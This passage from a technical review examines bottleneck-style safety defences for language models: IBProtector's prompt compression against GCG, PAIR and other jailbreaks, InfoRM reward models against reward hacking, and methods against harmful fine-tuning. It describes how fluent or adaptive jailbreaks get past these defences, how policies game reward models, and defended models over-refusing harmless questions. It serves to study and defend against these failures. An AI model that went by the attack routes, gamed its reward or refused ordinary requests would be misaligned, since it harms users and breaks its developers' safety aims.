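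Steering tests address part of that concern. The researchers added a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Across 72 random concepts, text from the steered pretrained model scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt instead gave scores of 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Further training, including practice at responding to steering, raised the steered scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The directions affect the text, but these edits reach beyond the concept module, so they don't show how much control the labelled activations have by themselves.

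Guide Labs presents concept control as a safety method. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that concept control can replace thousands of safety training examples, and its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that elicits instructions for explosive devices. Testing that claim would require attack success rates with the relevant concepts suppressed and over-refusal rates for harmless chemistry questions that use the same concepts, but the scores for 72 random concepts include neither.

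## Compressing the prompt before the model reads it

The designs described so far put a bottleneck inside the model, but *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts one in front of it. Its system, IBProtector, uses a small language model to choose which tokens of a prompt to keep, replaces the rest with full stops, and passes the result to a chat model whose weights stay the same. A jailbreak usually surrounds a harmful request with material that makes a refusal less likely. If the small model removes that material, the chat model should recognise the request as harmful and refuse it.

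This arrangement has no bypass path, because the chat model never receives the original prompt. Compression also removes words from harmless prompts, and the missing detail reduces the model's capability. In the group's own tests, attacks succeeded far less often, and the model refused almost no additional trivia questions. A later comparison by the developers of a rival defence found weaker protection and, on several models, clearly worse answers to ordinary requests.

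### One prompt through the extractor

The extractor is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, plus a small output layer. It assigns each token t a probability πₜ, and the token is randomly kept or dropped according to that probability. In the published pseudocode, this random sampling happens in use as well as in training, so the same prompt can lose different tokens each time.

An invented example is the prompt "As a jolly pirate who always helps, tell me how to bake rye bread without yeast." If each word counts as one token, the extractor might assign these probabilities.

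| Words | Chance of keeping each word | One possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As a jolly pirate who always helps | 20% | . . . pirate . . . |
| tell me | 30% | . . |
| how to bake rye bread | 90% | how to bake rye bread |
| without | 60% | without |
| yeast | 90% | yeast |

The chat model then receives a row of full stops, the word "pirate" and the intact question about bread. If the question had been harmful, the model would have received it with most of the role-play removed. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the refusal still has to come from the chat model's safety training. In four cases out of ten, though, compression would also remove the word "without", and the model might give the user a recipe with yeast.

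### The objective and its trivial solutions

Liu and colleagues start from the usual bottleneck trade-off and look for the masked prompt X_sub that minimises

α I(X; X_sub) − I(Y; X_sub)

Here X is the original prompt and Y is the expected answer, which is a refusal for an attack and a normal reply for a harmless question. A large α means heavy compression. In practice, they train the extractor on a tractable substitute:

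L = L_info + α (L_M + λ L_con)

L_M = Σ [ πₜ log(πₜ / r) + (1 − πₜ) log((1 − πₜ) / (1 − r)) ]

L_con = (1/T) Σ |πₜ₊₁ − πₜ|

L_info = −Σ log p(Yₜ | masked prompt, earlier answer tokens) + Σ KL( predictions from masked prompt ‖ predictions from full prompt )

L_M pulls every probability towards a target rate r, which is 0.5 by default. L_con penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens, so the extractor keeps phrases rather than scattered words. The first part of L_info rewards masks that lead the chat model to the expected answer, and the second part keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the full prompt. T is the number of tokens, and the default weights are α = 0.5 and λ = 1.

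The substitute is designed to avoid trivial solutions to the plain objective, which are masks that score well without picking out the meaningful part of a prompt. One such mask keeps common words like "the", which contain few bits, and drops the rarer words that identify the request. L_M removes this incentive by applying the same penalty to every token.

Another trivial solution is called signalling. The extractor could detect that a prompt calls for a refusal and encode this in the pattern of the mask. If the chat model tends to output an apology when it receives mostly full stops, the extractor could blank out every attack, and the masked prompts would predict refusals very well while giving the chat model no information about the request. The KL part of L_info discourages this, because a blank prompt leads to very different predictions from the full one.

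When a jailbreak succeeds, the KL part also pushes training in the wrong direction, because the full prompt makes the model comply. This conflict is probably confined to the first few tokens of the answer, because both sets of predictions are conditioned on the earlier tokens of the expected answer, and even a jailbroken model will usually finish a refusal that has already begun. The paper includes no run without the KL part, so the effect of that part is unknown.

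L_M is a weaker limit than the mutual information it replaces. At r = 0.5, it works like the penalty on Safe Transformer's unsupervised bits and is zero when every token has an even chance of being kept. The resulting mask carries no information about the prompt, yet half the words still reach the model. L_M therefore limits the information in the mask's pattern but not in the words that are kept. It also doesn't favour short prompts, because the penalty is the same whether the extractor is certain to keep a token or certain to drop it. In practice, the compression was light. On two measures of text similarity, the masked attack prompts were about as close to the originals as prompts with 10% masked at random.

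### Attack success

The group protected two chat models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, against two kinds of attack, GCG and PAIR. GCG automatically searches for a string of odd characters to append to the request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request as a fluent scenario. The training set contained 400 prompts from each attack and 400 trivia questions, and training took 15–25 minutes.

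The table gives attack success rates in percent on 120 held-out requests. The last two rows show the share of 230 trivia questions that the model answered without a refusal phrase. The fine-tuned control was trained on the same kinds of prompt. RA-LLM is an earlier defence that deletes tokens at random.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuned control | RA-LLM | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, PAIR | 87.5 | 62.5 | 34.2 | 19.2 |
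| Vicuna, GCG | 82.5 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2, PAIR | 67.5 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-2, GCG | 27.5 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Vicuna, trivia answered | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 96.5 |
| Llama-2, trivia answered | 98.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

IBProtector beat the control by 12 to 43 points, so training data alone doesn't explain its results. RA-LLM, which deletes tokens at random and needs no training, achieved about 90% of IBProtector's reduction against GCG and between half and four fifths of it against PAIR. RA-LLM normally combines the results of several random deletions, but the group allowed it only one. Most of the benefit on these tests evidently comes from damaging the attack prompt, and the rest comes from learning which tokens to keep.

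The success rates also make the defence look better than it is, because any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" counts as a blocked attack, so a confused reply can be counted as a refusal. When the researchers filled the gaps with random tokens instead of full stops, PAIR's success rate against Llama-2 fell from 16.7% to 1.7%. But GPT-4's average harm rating for the same answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.13 to 1.37, and the share of trivia questions answered fell to 67.4%.

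Some of the undefended "successes" were not harmful either. Llama-2 without a defence had an attack success rate of 67.5% under PAIR but an average harm score of only 1.62. If every success had scored at least 2, the average would have been at least 1.675, so GPT-4 must have given some successes the lowest score, 1. In an example from the paper's appendix, a PAIR prompt asks how a content creator can reach a large audience. The original Llama-2 gave ordinary advice. When the prompt was masked, the model called the question unclear and potentially harmful, and declined to give that advice. The keyword test counts this as a success for the defence, but a user would call it over-refusal.

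### New attacks, new models and running time

Against three kinds of attack not used in training, IBProtector cut the success rate from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on Llama-2. Much of its advantage over the fine-tuned controls disappeared on these attacks, which succeeded 26.8% of the time against the Vicuna control and 5.1% against the Llama-2 control. The Vicuna control also had a slightly lower GPT-4 harm score than IBProtector.

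Liu and colleagues also placed the extractor they had trained for Vicuna-13B in front of six other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reduced PAIR's success more than random perturbation did. In a test of cipher attacks, it lowered the Caesar cipher's success rate against GPT-4 from 56% to 24%. But the researchers masked the requests before encoding them, so the extractor worked on plain text that a real attacker would never supply.

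In the hardest test, PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model for up to 20 rounds. On 50 requests, IBProtector reduced PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 92% to 52% and raised the average number of rounds from 6 to 16. Against Llama-2, the success rate fell from 52% to 36%. The defence makes a persistent attacker work harder, but such an attacker can still succeed much more often than the 19.2% reported in the main table.

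The extractor adds little delay, raising the average time per prompt from 4.59 to 4.89 seconds, or about 6.5%. A defence that has the chat model summarise each prompt took 9.28 seconds.

### What harmless prompts lose

The test on 230 trivia questions measured only how often the model refused, so a wrong answer counted as much as a right one. The extractor had also trained on 400 questions from the same dataset. Trivia questions are also unusually easy to answer when words are missing. One question described an American food made from fried cornmeal bread and listed its ingredients. The mask damaged several of the ingredients, but the model still named hush puppies from the remaining clues.

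Compression should do more damage to prompts with less redundancy. A program can fail because of one missing bracket, and a translator or proofreader needs the exact wording of a quotation. If each token independently has a 95% chance of being kept, a line of 20 tokens stays intact 36% of the time and a function of 100 tokens only 0.6% of the time. In code and quotations, the model may also mistake the full stops that replace removed tokens for part of the original text. In a long document, the risk is losing names, figures and negations that appear only once.

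Liu and colleagues didn't measure any of this. They limited prompts to 400 tokens, and their only other test of harmless prompts used 100 questions with mild swear words to check for false alarms. They did find that a larger α sharply reduced the share of trivia questions answered, so heavy compression hurts performance even on these easy prompts.

### Later comparisons

The best evidence on answer quality comes from *EvoDefense*, in which Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared IBProtector with their own defence and several others. They trained one extractor on Llama-2-7B and used it for seven other models. They measured usefulness by how often a language model preferred the tested model's answers to everyday requests over those from an older OpenAI model. They measured safety with an attack that revises its strategy for up to 20 rounds against the defended model. The table shows both measures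 as percentages.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | RA-LLM | IBProtector | Win rate: no defence | RA-LLM | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 30.5 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 79.8 | 42.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 80.7 | 46.8 | 79.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.4 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 18.8 | 36.9 | 92.6 | 37.9 | 71.4 |

Three of the four models lost 17 to 21 points of win rate with IBProtector, a drop that didn't show up at all in the trivia test. Newer commercial models lost less: 0.8 points for GPT-5-chat, 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash and 8.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models may be better at guessing missing words, but Llama-3-8B lost only 0.9 points, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

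Random deletion stopped the adaptive attack better than IBProtector on three of the four models, and on all four when the group repeated the test with AdvBench requests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, also found RA-LLM among the strongest defences they tested on Vicuna-7B. But random deletion ruined the answers to ordinary requests. These results suggest that the learned mask helps mainly by preserving task content, and that it is little or no safer than random deletion once attackers adapt.

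EvoDefense allowed attack success rates of 5.6–11.3% in the same test and lowered the win rate by less than three points. A classifier sends requests it considers safe, including most harmless prompts, to the chat model unchanged, and a guard model replaces the rest with a summary and instructions for a safe response. The comparison favours EvoDefense because its developers trained it on examples of the same attack but did not give IBProtector the retraining for each model that Liu and colleagues recommend.

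On Llama-3-8B, a different attack called AutoDAN succeeded 5.0% of the time without a defence and 34.1% with IBProtector. The *EvoDefense* paper treats this as instability in IBProtector, but the result needs particular caution because the rate also rose to 37.8% with a defence that only checks finished answers. Such a check can only block harmful answers, so some other difference between the runs probably contributed to the increase.

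None of these attackers had the extractor's weights. They revised their prompts after seeing the model's replies, but they did not search for wording that the extractor would preserve.

### When there is nothing to strip away

IBProtector did much better against GCG's odd suffixes than against PAIR's fluent scenarios. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) offer a reason in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They tested six defences that inspect or alter prompts, though not IBProtector, with 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks on six open models. Several of the defences rely on the adversarial part of a prompt being in one place, where deletion or noise can destroy it. In a fluent jailbreak, the harmful intent is spread through the meaning of the whole text. One defence deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and checks what remains, and deleting more tokens did not change the attack success rate. A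 trained extractor is better at choosing what to delete, but it faces the same difficulty when the story and the request are inseparable, or when an attacker divides a request among several harmless-looking messages.

Compression can also help a model without removing anything from the user's prompt. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, trained a compressor on 221,000 examples to reduce a prompt to its underlying intention. Their system adds this short version to the system prompt. Across three models and four attacks, average attack success fell from 35% to 1%. GPT-4's average accuracy on four ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, was 72.0% with the defence and 69.7% without it. A defence that randomly alters characters reduced it to 58.0%.

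SecurityLingua gives the model the original prompt along with the compressed one, so its protection can't come from limiting what the model receives. The paper does not compare the method with IBProtector or test it against attackers who adapt to the compressor. A simple experiment would compare attack success when a chat model receives only IBProtector's masked prompt and when it receives both the masked prompt and the original. If attack success were equally low in both cases, highlighting the request would be enough, and harmless prompts could keep all their words.

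## Bottlenecks in the reward models used for safety training

InfoRM's bottleneck acts only during training, unlike IBProtector's, which acts every time a user sends a prompt. It is part of the reward model, a separate network that scores a chat model's practice answers. The bottleneck compresses each answer to 128 or 256 noisy numbers, which the reward model uses to compute the score. If those numbers leave out irrelevant features such as length, the chat model can't raise its score just by writing more.

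The finished chat model contains no bottleneck, so a bottleneck in the reward model can make it safer or less capable only through the reward scores used to train it. In its developers' experiments, InfoRM made training more stable, and GPT-4 rated the resulting answers as better. Liu and Shukla found in *Compression at a Cost* (listed for ICML 2026) that such a bottleneck also weakened safety-related features. The two groups report opposite results on one benchmark.

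### How a reward model trains a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a chat model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they chose. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the chat model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Researchers call the chat model the policy at this stage.

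Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual formula. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted preference:

P(people prefer A to B) = logistic( r(A) − r(B) ), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. If the scores differ by 2, it predicts an 88% chance that they will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer people chose. The labels don't record why people chose it, so if more careful answers also tend to be longer, the reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding length.

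Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits such flaws to get higher scores without giving answers that people would prefer. The problem tends to appear late in training, when the policy writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked about weird Christmas traditions, listed three, and then repeatedly wished the user a happy holiday season. Another model answered a question about soil for cacti and then drifted into advice on moving succulents outdoors. Reward hacking can also cause over-refusal, since a policy that earns high scores by refusing harmful requests may start refusing ordinary ones.

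A reward model can learn to prefer longer texts even when its training data doesn't favour them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a standard reward model on pairs in which the preferred texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected texts 707. On a separate benchmark, its scores still correlated with length (0.53). Part of that correlation may be legitimate, since fuller answers are sometimes better.

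The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The penalty makes training more stable but discourages useful changes along with harmful ones.

### InfoRM's objective and loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put the constraint in the reward model instead. Let X be a pair of answers, S the latent code and Y the human ranking. Training maximises

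I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

The first term is the preference information, meaning what the code reveals about the ranking. The second is the bottleneck information, which is whatever else the code retains about the answers once the ranking is known. Because S depends only on X and random noise, the second term equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y), and the objective becomes

(1 + β) I(S;Y) − β I(X;S)

This is the ordinary bottleneck trade-off with slightly different weights. To get a trainable loss, the group replaced I(X;S|Y) with I(X;S), which is at least as large, and then applied the variational bounds of Alemi and colleagues.

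The encoder is a language model with a new final layer that turns each answer x into a noisy code s, and a small network g converts the code into a reward. Using the preference formula as the decoder's prediction gives the loss for a chosen answer x_w and a rejected answer x_l:

L = −log logistic( g(s_w) − g(s_l) ) + β [ KL( p(s|x_w) ‖ N(0,I) ) + KL( p(s|x_l) ‖ N(0,I) ) ]

The first part is the standard reward model loss. The second is the usual KL penalty on each code, with a standard Gaussian prior, N(0,I). There is no bypass path because g receives only the code.

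In a simplified case, two answers differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as which is longer, and this feature matches the human choice with probability p. If both outcomes are equally common, a sharper form of the data processing inequality limits the code's information about the choice to (2p − 1)² times its information about the feature. Encoding the feature is worthwhile only if β is below (2p − 1)². At β = 0.1, the setting that worked best in the group's later experiments, the threshold is p ≈ 66%, so the bottleneck discards a feature that matches the choice 60% of the time but keeps one that matches it 70% of the time.

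The real loss encodes each answer separately and many features act together, so the exact threshold is only illustrative. But the bottleneck still removes features that predict the labels weakly, whether or not they relate to quality. It could keep length if length predicts the labels well, and lose a subtle sign of harm. Li and colleagues similarly point out that InfoRM doesn't constrain any particular bias, so it can't guarantee that the bias is removed.

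### A simulation with a known standard

Reward hacking is hard to measure with human raters because they cannot rate every answer a policy produces during training. In 2024, Miao and colleagues therefore replaced human judgement with a larger reward model based on Vicuna-7B, which they called the gold model. It ranked pairs of answers to about 20,000 instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on its rankings. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

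With a standard reward model, the policy's score from the small model kept rising late in training while its gold score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, with or without the wrong labels. InfoRM also stayed fairly stable when the policy trained on prompts from a different dataset, where the standard model did much worse. A KL penalty helped the standard model up to a coefficient of 0.001, but larger values lowered the final gold score, and no setting matched InfoRM.

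This is good evidence that the bottleneck limits exploitation of a small reward model. But the gold model is also a neural network trained on preference data, so it may share some of the small models' flaws. A policy that exploited a shared flaw would look like a success in this test.

### Distance from normal answers

The group also found a use for the latent space itself. Hacked answers tended to have codes far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. The 2025 version of InfoRM measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

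D(s) = √( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) )

Here m and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting model's answers. The formula measures each shift relative to the usual variation in its direction. If those codes have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 along two independent axes, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 along the first axis and 5 along the second.

Miao and colleagues use this distance as a penalty, so the policy maximises

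r(x) − γ D(x)

At γ = 0.1, the recommended value, an answer ten units further from normal has to score one point higher to be worthwhile. Unlike a KL penalty, this doesn't constrain individual tokens, so the policy can change its wording freely as long as the answer's code stays close to normal.

They also derive the penalty from caution about an uncertain reward. Suppose the reward is linear in the code, θ·s, and training data only narrows the true weights to an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, namely (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B. The lowest reward consistent with the data is

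θ̂·s − √B · √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

The last factor is the Mahalanobis distance from zero, and measuring from m instead gives the penalty above. The argument assumes a linear reward, but InfoRM's decoder is nonlinear. It also assumes that the preference data resembles the starting model's answers. In the experiments, the preference data came from Anthropic, but the starting models were trained on a different collection of conversations. The derivation therefore makes the penalty plausible, but its usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

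The group's detector is a statistical test. If normal codes follow a Gaussian distribution in 128 dimensions, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for 1% of normal answers. Answers above such a threshold count as outliers, and the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of answers that are outliers. MOP replaces the 2024 detector, which grouped answers into clusters and measured how far each cluster lay from the nearest normal answer.

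To check that outliers were hacked answers, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 flag answers that were repetitive, overcautious or off topic. Across four models and 15 datasets, the flagged answers had much larger distances than the rest. Two simpler measures, Euclidean and cosine distance, did not clearly separate flagged answers from the others. Outliers in the latent space of a standard reward model were not a reliable sign of hacking either. During training with a standard reward model, the outlier share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using this signal to stop training produced a better policy than the KL penalty did.

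The evidence consists of plots, without detection or false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how well the test would work on individual answers. The group removed the most unusual normal answers before estimating the distribution, to make it closer to a Gaussian. This reduces the estimated spread, so the test probably flags more than 1% of normal answers. If a policy was trained with the distance penalty, a low outlier share is weak evidence against hacking, because training directly reduced the quantity that the detector measures.

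### Results with four chat models

The 2025 experiments used Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference datasets, and the policies then trained on equal numbers of prompts from each. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers, judging every pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first or second answer.

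The table gives the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, in percentage points. "Standard" means a policy trained with a standard reward model.

| Model | Test prompts | InfoRM against standard | InfoRM against standard with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Helpfulness | 44.6 | 54.5 | 56.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Harmlessness | 56.0 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
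| Llama3-8B | Helpfulness | 20.4 | 51.0 | 64.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Harmlessness | 62.7 | −2.2 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | 66.9 | 61.4 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmlessness | 59.1 | 4.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness | 57.7 | 47.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmlessness | 63.8 | −8.1 | 6.8 |

The standard reward model is a better control than most in the chat-model experiments, because it learned from the same preference data and lacks only the bottleneck. Compression therefore probably explains the large leads in the first column. But developers rarely run reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and when the standard policy had one, InfoRM's lead on harmlessness almost disappeared. On Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM lost slightly more comparisons than it won.

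The distance penalty restored a lead on harmlessness for all four models, though a small one for Qwen2.5-7B. InfoRM with an ordinary KL penalty was nearly as harmless. InfoRM with the distance penalty led it by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness, but by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness. The main advantage of the distance penalty over the KL penalty is therefore that it reduces helpfulness less.

Miao and colleagues attribute InfoRM's weaker results on harmlessness to remaining reward hacking, which harmlessness prompts seem to encourage. In a separate test, training used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts. InfoRM without the distance penalty won 44.4% of that test's harmlessness comparisons against the standard policy with a KL penalty and lost 11.4%.

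None of these figures is an attack success rate, and the evaluation did not include jailbreaks. GPT-4 was told to pick the answer people would prefer, not the safer one, so a policy could win on harmlessness prompts by refusing in a less repetitive way. The group also says, with examples, that InfoRM reduces over-refusal, but it reports no refusal rate on XSTest or a similar test set.

On Llama2-7B, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with the standard reward model, and the distance penalty reduced length further. On the same model, the win rate on helpfulness prompts was highest at β = 0.1. The outlier share rose sharply late in training at smaller values of β, but not at 0.1 or above. The group advises against going much higher than 0.1, because heavier compression could remove useful information about preferences.

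### InfoRM in another group's tests

Li and colleagues used InfoRM as a baseline for their own method, DIR, which penalises information about a bias that the developer names in advance. In one experiment, they planted a false cue in the training data by adding the words "Yes, you are right." to some answers. In one version, the phrase appeared in 80% of the pairs and marked the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the worse answer in each test pair.

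The standard reward model and InfoRM were both 86.4% accurate on unaltered pairs. On the altered pairs, the standard model's accuracy fell to 79.7% and InfoRM's to 84.0%. InfoRM also beat the standard model on altered pairs in all eight other versions of the experiment, although sometimes by less than a point. These results support the claim that the bottleneck weakens spurious features, and they come from researchers with no stake in InfoRM. They also fit the selection rule, since a cue that predicts 70% of the labels is clearly relevant to the training data, and some of its influence survived.

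The results on ability were less favourable. The group trained two Llama-based policies with several reward models and averaged their accuracy on nine tests, including GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.83 | 63.31 | 62.80 | 66.20 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 55.68 | 56.94 | 55.34 | 59.25 |

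InfoRM left both policies slightly below their starting point. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it moved no test score by more than about two points, whereas the standard reward model raised TriviaQA by 16 points and lowered Race, a reading test, by nearly 13. InfoRM may therefore have changed the policy very little. A compressed reward that barely distinguishes between answers would make training stable, but the policy would also learn less from it.

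Some evidence supports this explanation. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers affects training, as does their accuracy. Measuring that variance for InfoRM would be easy. But in the GPT-4 comparisons, InfoRM's policies clearly improved on their starting models, so weak scores can't generally explain its stability. The settings also differed, and Li and colleagues had a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline.

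### Features before and after the bottleneck

Neither win rates nor test scores show what the bottleneck removed. Liu and Shukla examined this with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a network's hidden states into features that people can interpret. A typical sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU( W_enc h + b )

ĥ = W_dec f + c

and minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here h is a hidden state and ĥ its reconstruction. The feature vector f is usually much wider than h, but the last term keeps most of f's entries at zero. Unlike an information bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder is trained to preserve the hidden state and describe it with a few active features. To interpret a feature, researchers look for texts that activate it strongly. One feature might respond to insults and another to medical warnings.

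Several groups have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used them to find features related to safety. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that affect the reward and includes a high-scoring answer built by hand from them. Such features could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

Liu and Shukla trained reward models with a bottleneck on safety-oriented preference data. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck, and tracked which features survived at different values of β. Spurious features disappeared entirely, while safety-related features survived but weakened. On RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models, standard reward models scored higher on average than the best bottleneck setting. Liu and Shukla call this result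 a "massive alignment tax" and describe the compressed models as specialised safety auditors.

The published abstract gives no scores or values of β, so the size of this loss is unclear. The models could be specialists, as described, and still have weaker safety features. If all the spurious features vanish and the safety features only shrink, the safety features make up a larger share of what remains, even though each carries a weaker signal.

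The 100% figure also depends on the sparse autoencoders used to measure it. *Interpretability as Compression* warns that training sparse autoencoders only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide ones, so the number of features is partly a product of the design. A feature can also seem to vanish because the second autoencoder divides the same information differently. Training a classifier to predict a spurious attribute, such as relative length, from the compressed code would be a more direct test.

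### The conflict over RewardBench

The two bodies of work may differ partly because they measure different things. The InfoRM experiments mostly concern the stability of policy training, while RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two fixed answers. This may not be the full explanation, because Miao and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, and InfoRM did better on all four parts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs for comparison.

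| Model | RewardBench: standard | RewardBench: InfoRM | Harmlessness pairs: standard | Harmlessness pairs: InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.90 | 68.70 | 72.26 | 72.65 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.93 | 71.17 | 70.31 | 72.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.00 | 72.10 | 73.60 | 73.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.30 | 78.50 | 73.60 | 73.20 |

The two groups disagree about at least the direction of the effect on this benchmark. Their training data could explain this, since InfoRM's reward models learned from preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Liu and Shukla used safety-oriented data. If the labels mostly concern safety, a feature that distinguishes correct code from broken code is almost useless for predicting them, so compression removes it. A standard reward model isn't compressed this way and may retain the feature from pretraining, which would help it on a benchmark that covers more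 than safety.

Fine-tuning on narrow data can damage a reward model even without a bottleneck. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning reduced the angle between one reward model's representations of harmful and sound answers from 27.6° to 3.5°. A similar collapse occurred when the training data rewarded something as harmless as politeness. A standard reward model is therefore a fair control for a bottlenecked one only if both are trained on the same safety data.

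The groups' findings on safety are easier to reconcile. On Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, InfoRM's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the standard model's to 2.4 points above it, so compression did not noticeably harm its ranking of them. But a model with a weakened safety feature can still rank a pair correctly, because the better answer only has to score higher. The gap between the scores would be smaller, and the policy could more easily overcome it by exploiting something else. This could contribute to the remaining reward hacking on harmlessness prompts, but neither group has tested this.

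Even a real drop in RewardBench score wouldn't necessarily mean that a reward model is worse for training. Malik and colleagues compared scores on their newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, with performance in two uses. When each of 113 reward models was used to pick the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the results. TheMalik team also used 17 reward models to train separate policies with PPO. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had similar training prompts.

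*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggests a likely reason, which is that a benchmark uses answers from many sources, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which may look quite different. Reward hacking happens on the policy's answers. A bottleneck might therefore make a reward model less accurate at scoring finished answers but still safer to train against.

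Testing this would require training standard and compressed reward models on the same two datasets, one with only safety preferences and one that adds general preferences. Each model would be scored on RewardBench by category at several values of β, then used to train policies with and without a KL penalty. If compression lowered RewardBench scores only after safety-only training, the difference in data would explain the conflict. The policies' attack success and over-refusal rates would show whether any of the gains in stability make a chat model safer.

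## Constraining layers where information already converges

Like InfoRM, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) acts only during training and adds nothing to the finished chat model. Lu, Sha and colleagues designed it to preserve a model's refusals while a customer fine-tunes the model (*Safety Anchor*, ICML 2026). *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, ACL 2026) instead addresses models' tendency to refuse less reliably in languages missing from their safety training.

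In both SBR and LASA, "bottleneck" refers to a layer that the model already has, the last layer in SBR and one near the middle in LASA. Neither method narrows the hidden states or adds noise or compression, so the layer's channel capacity is unchanged. The two methods test whether a constraint or a classifier works better at a layer where the relevant information has already converged.

### Harmful fine-tuning

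Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, which makes harmful fine-tuning possible without access to the weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that ordinary datasets can also weaken refusals, though less than harmful ones do.

The safety signal seems to remain after fine-tuning on harmful examples. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 such examples. The models then complied with 97–98% of harmful requests on one coding benchmark, but simple classifiers could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the models' late hidden states, with an AUC above 0.97.

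Many defences limit how far training can move a model from its original state. Lu and colleagues tested three such limits by measuring how often a moderation model labelled answers to harmful queries as harmful.

- They penalised changes to the weights. Between steps 60 and 600, harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights barely moved (0.90 and 0.88).
- They penalised changes to the hidden states in all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, harmful responses rose from 12% to 59% at almost constant distance.
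- They restricted each weight matrix to updates of the form ΔW = BAᵀ, where A is a random vector that stays fixed and only B can learn. All eight random choices of A restored harmful answers in more than 65% of cases.

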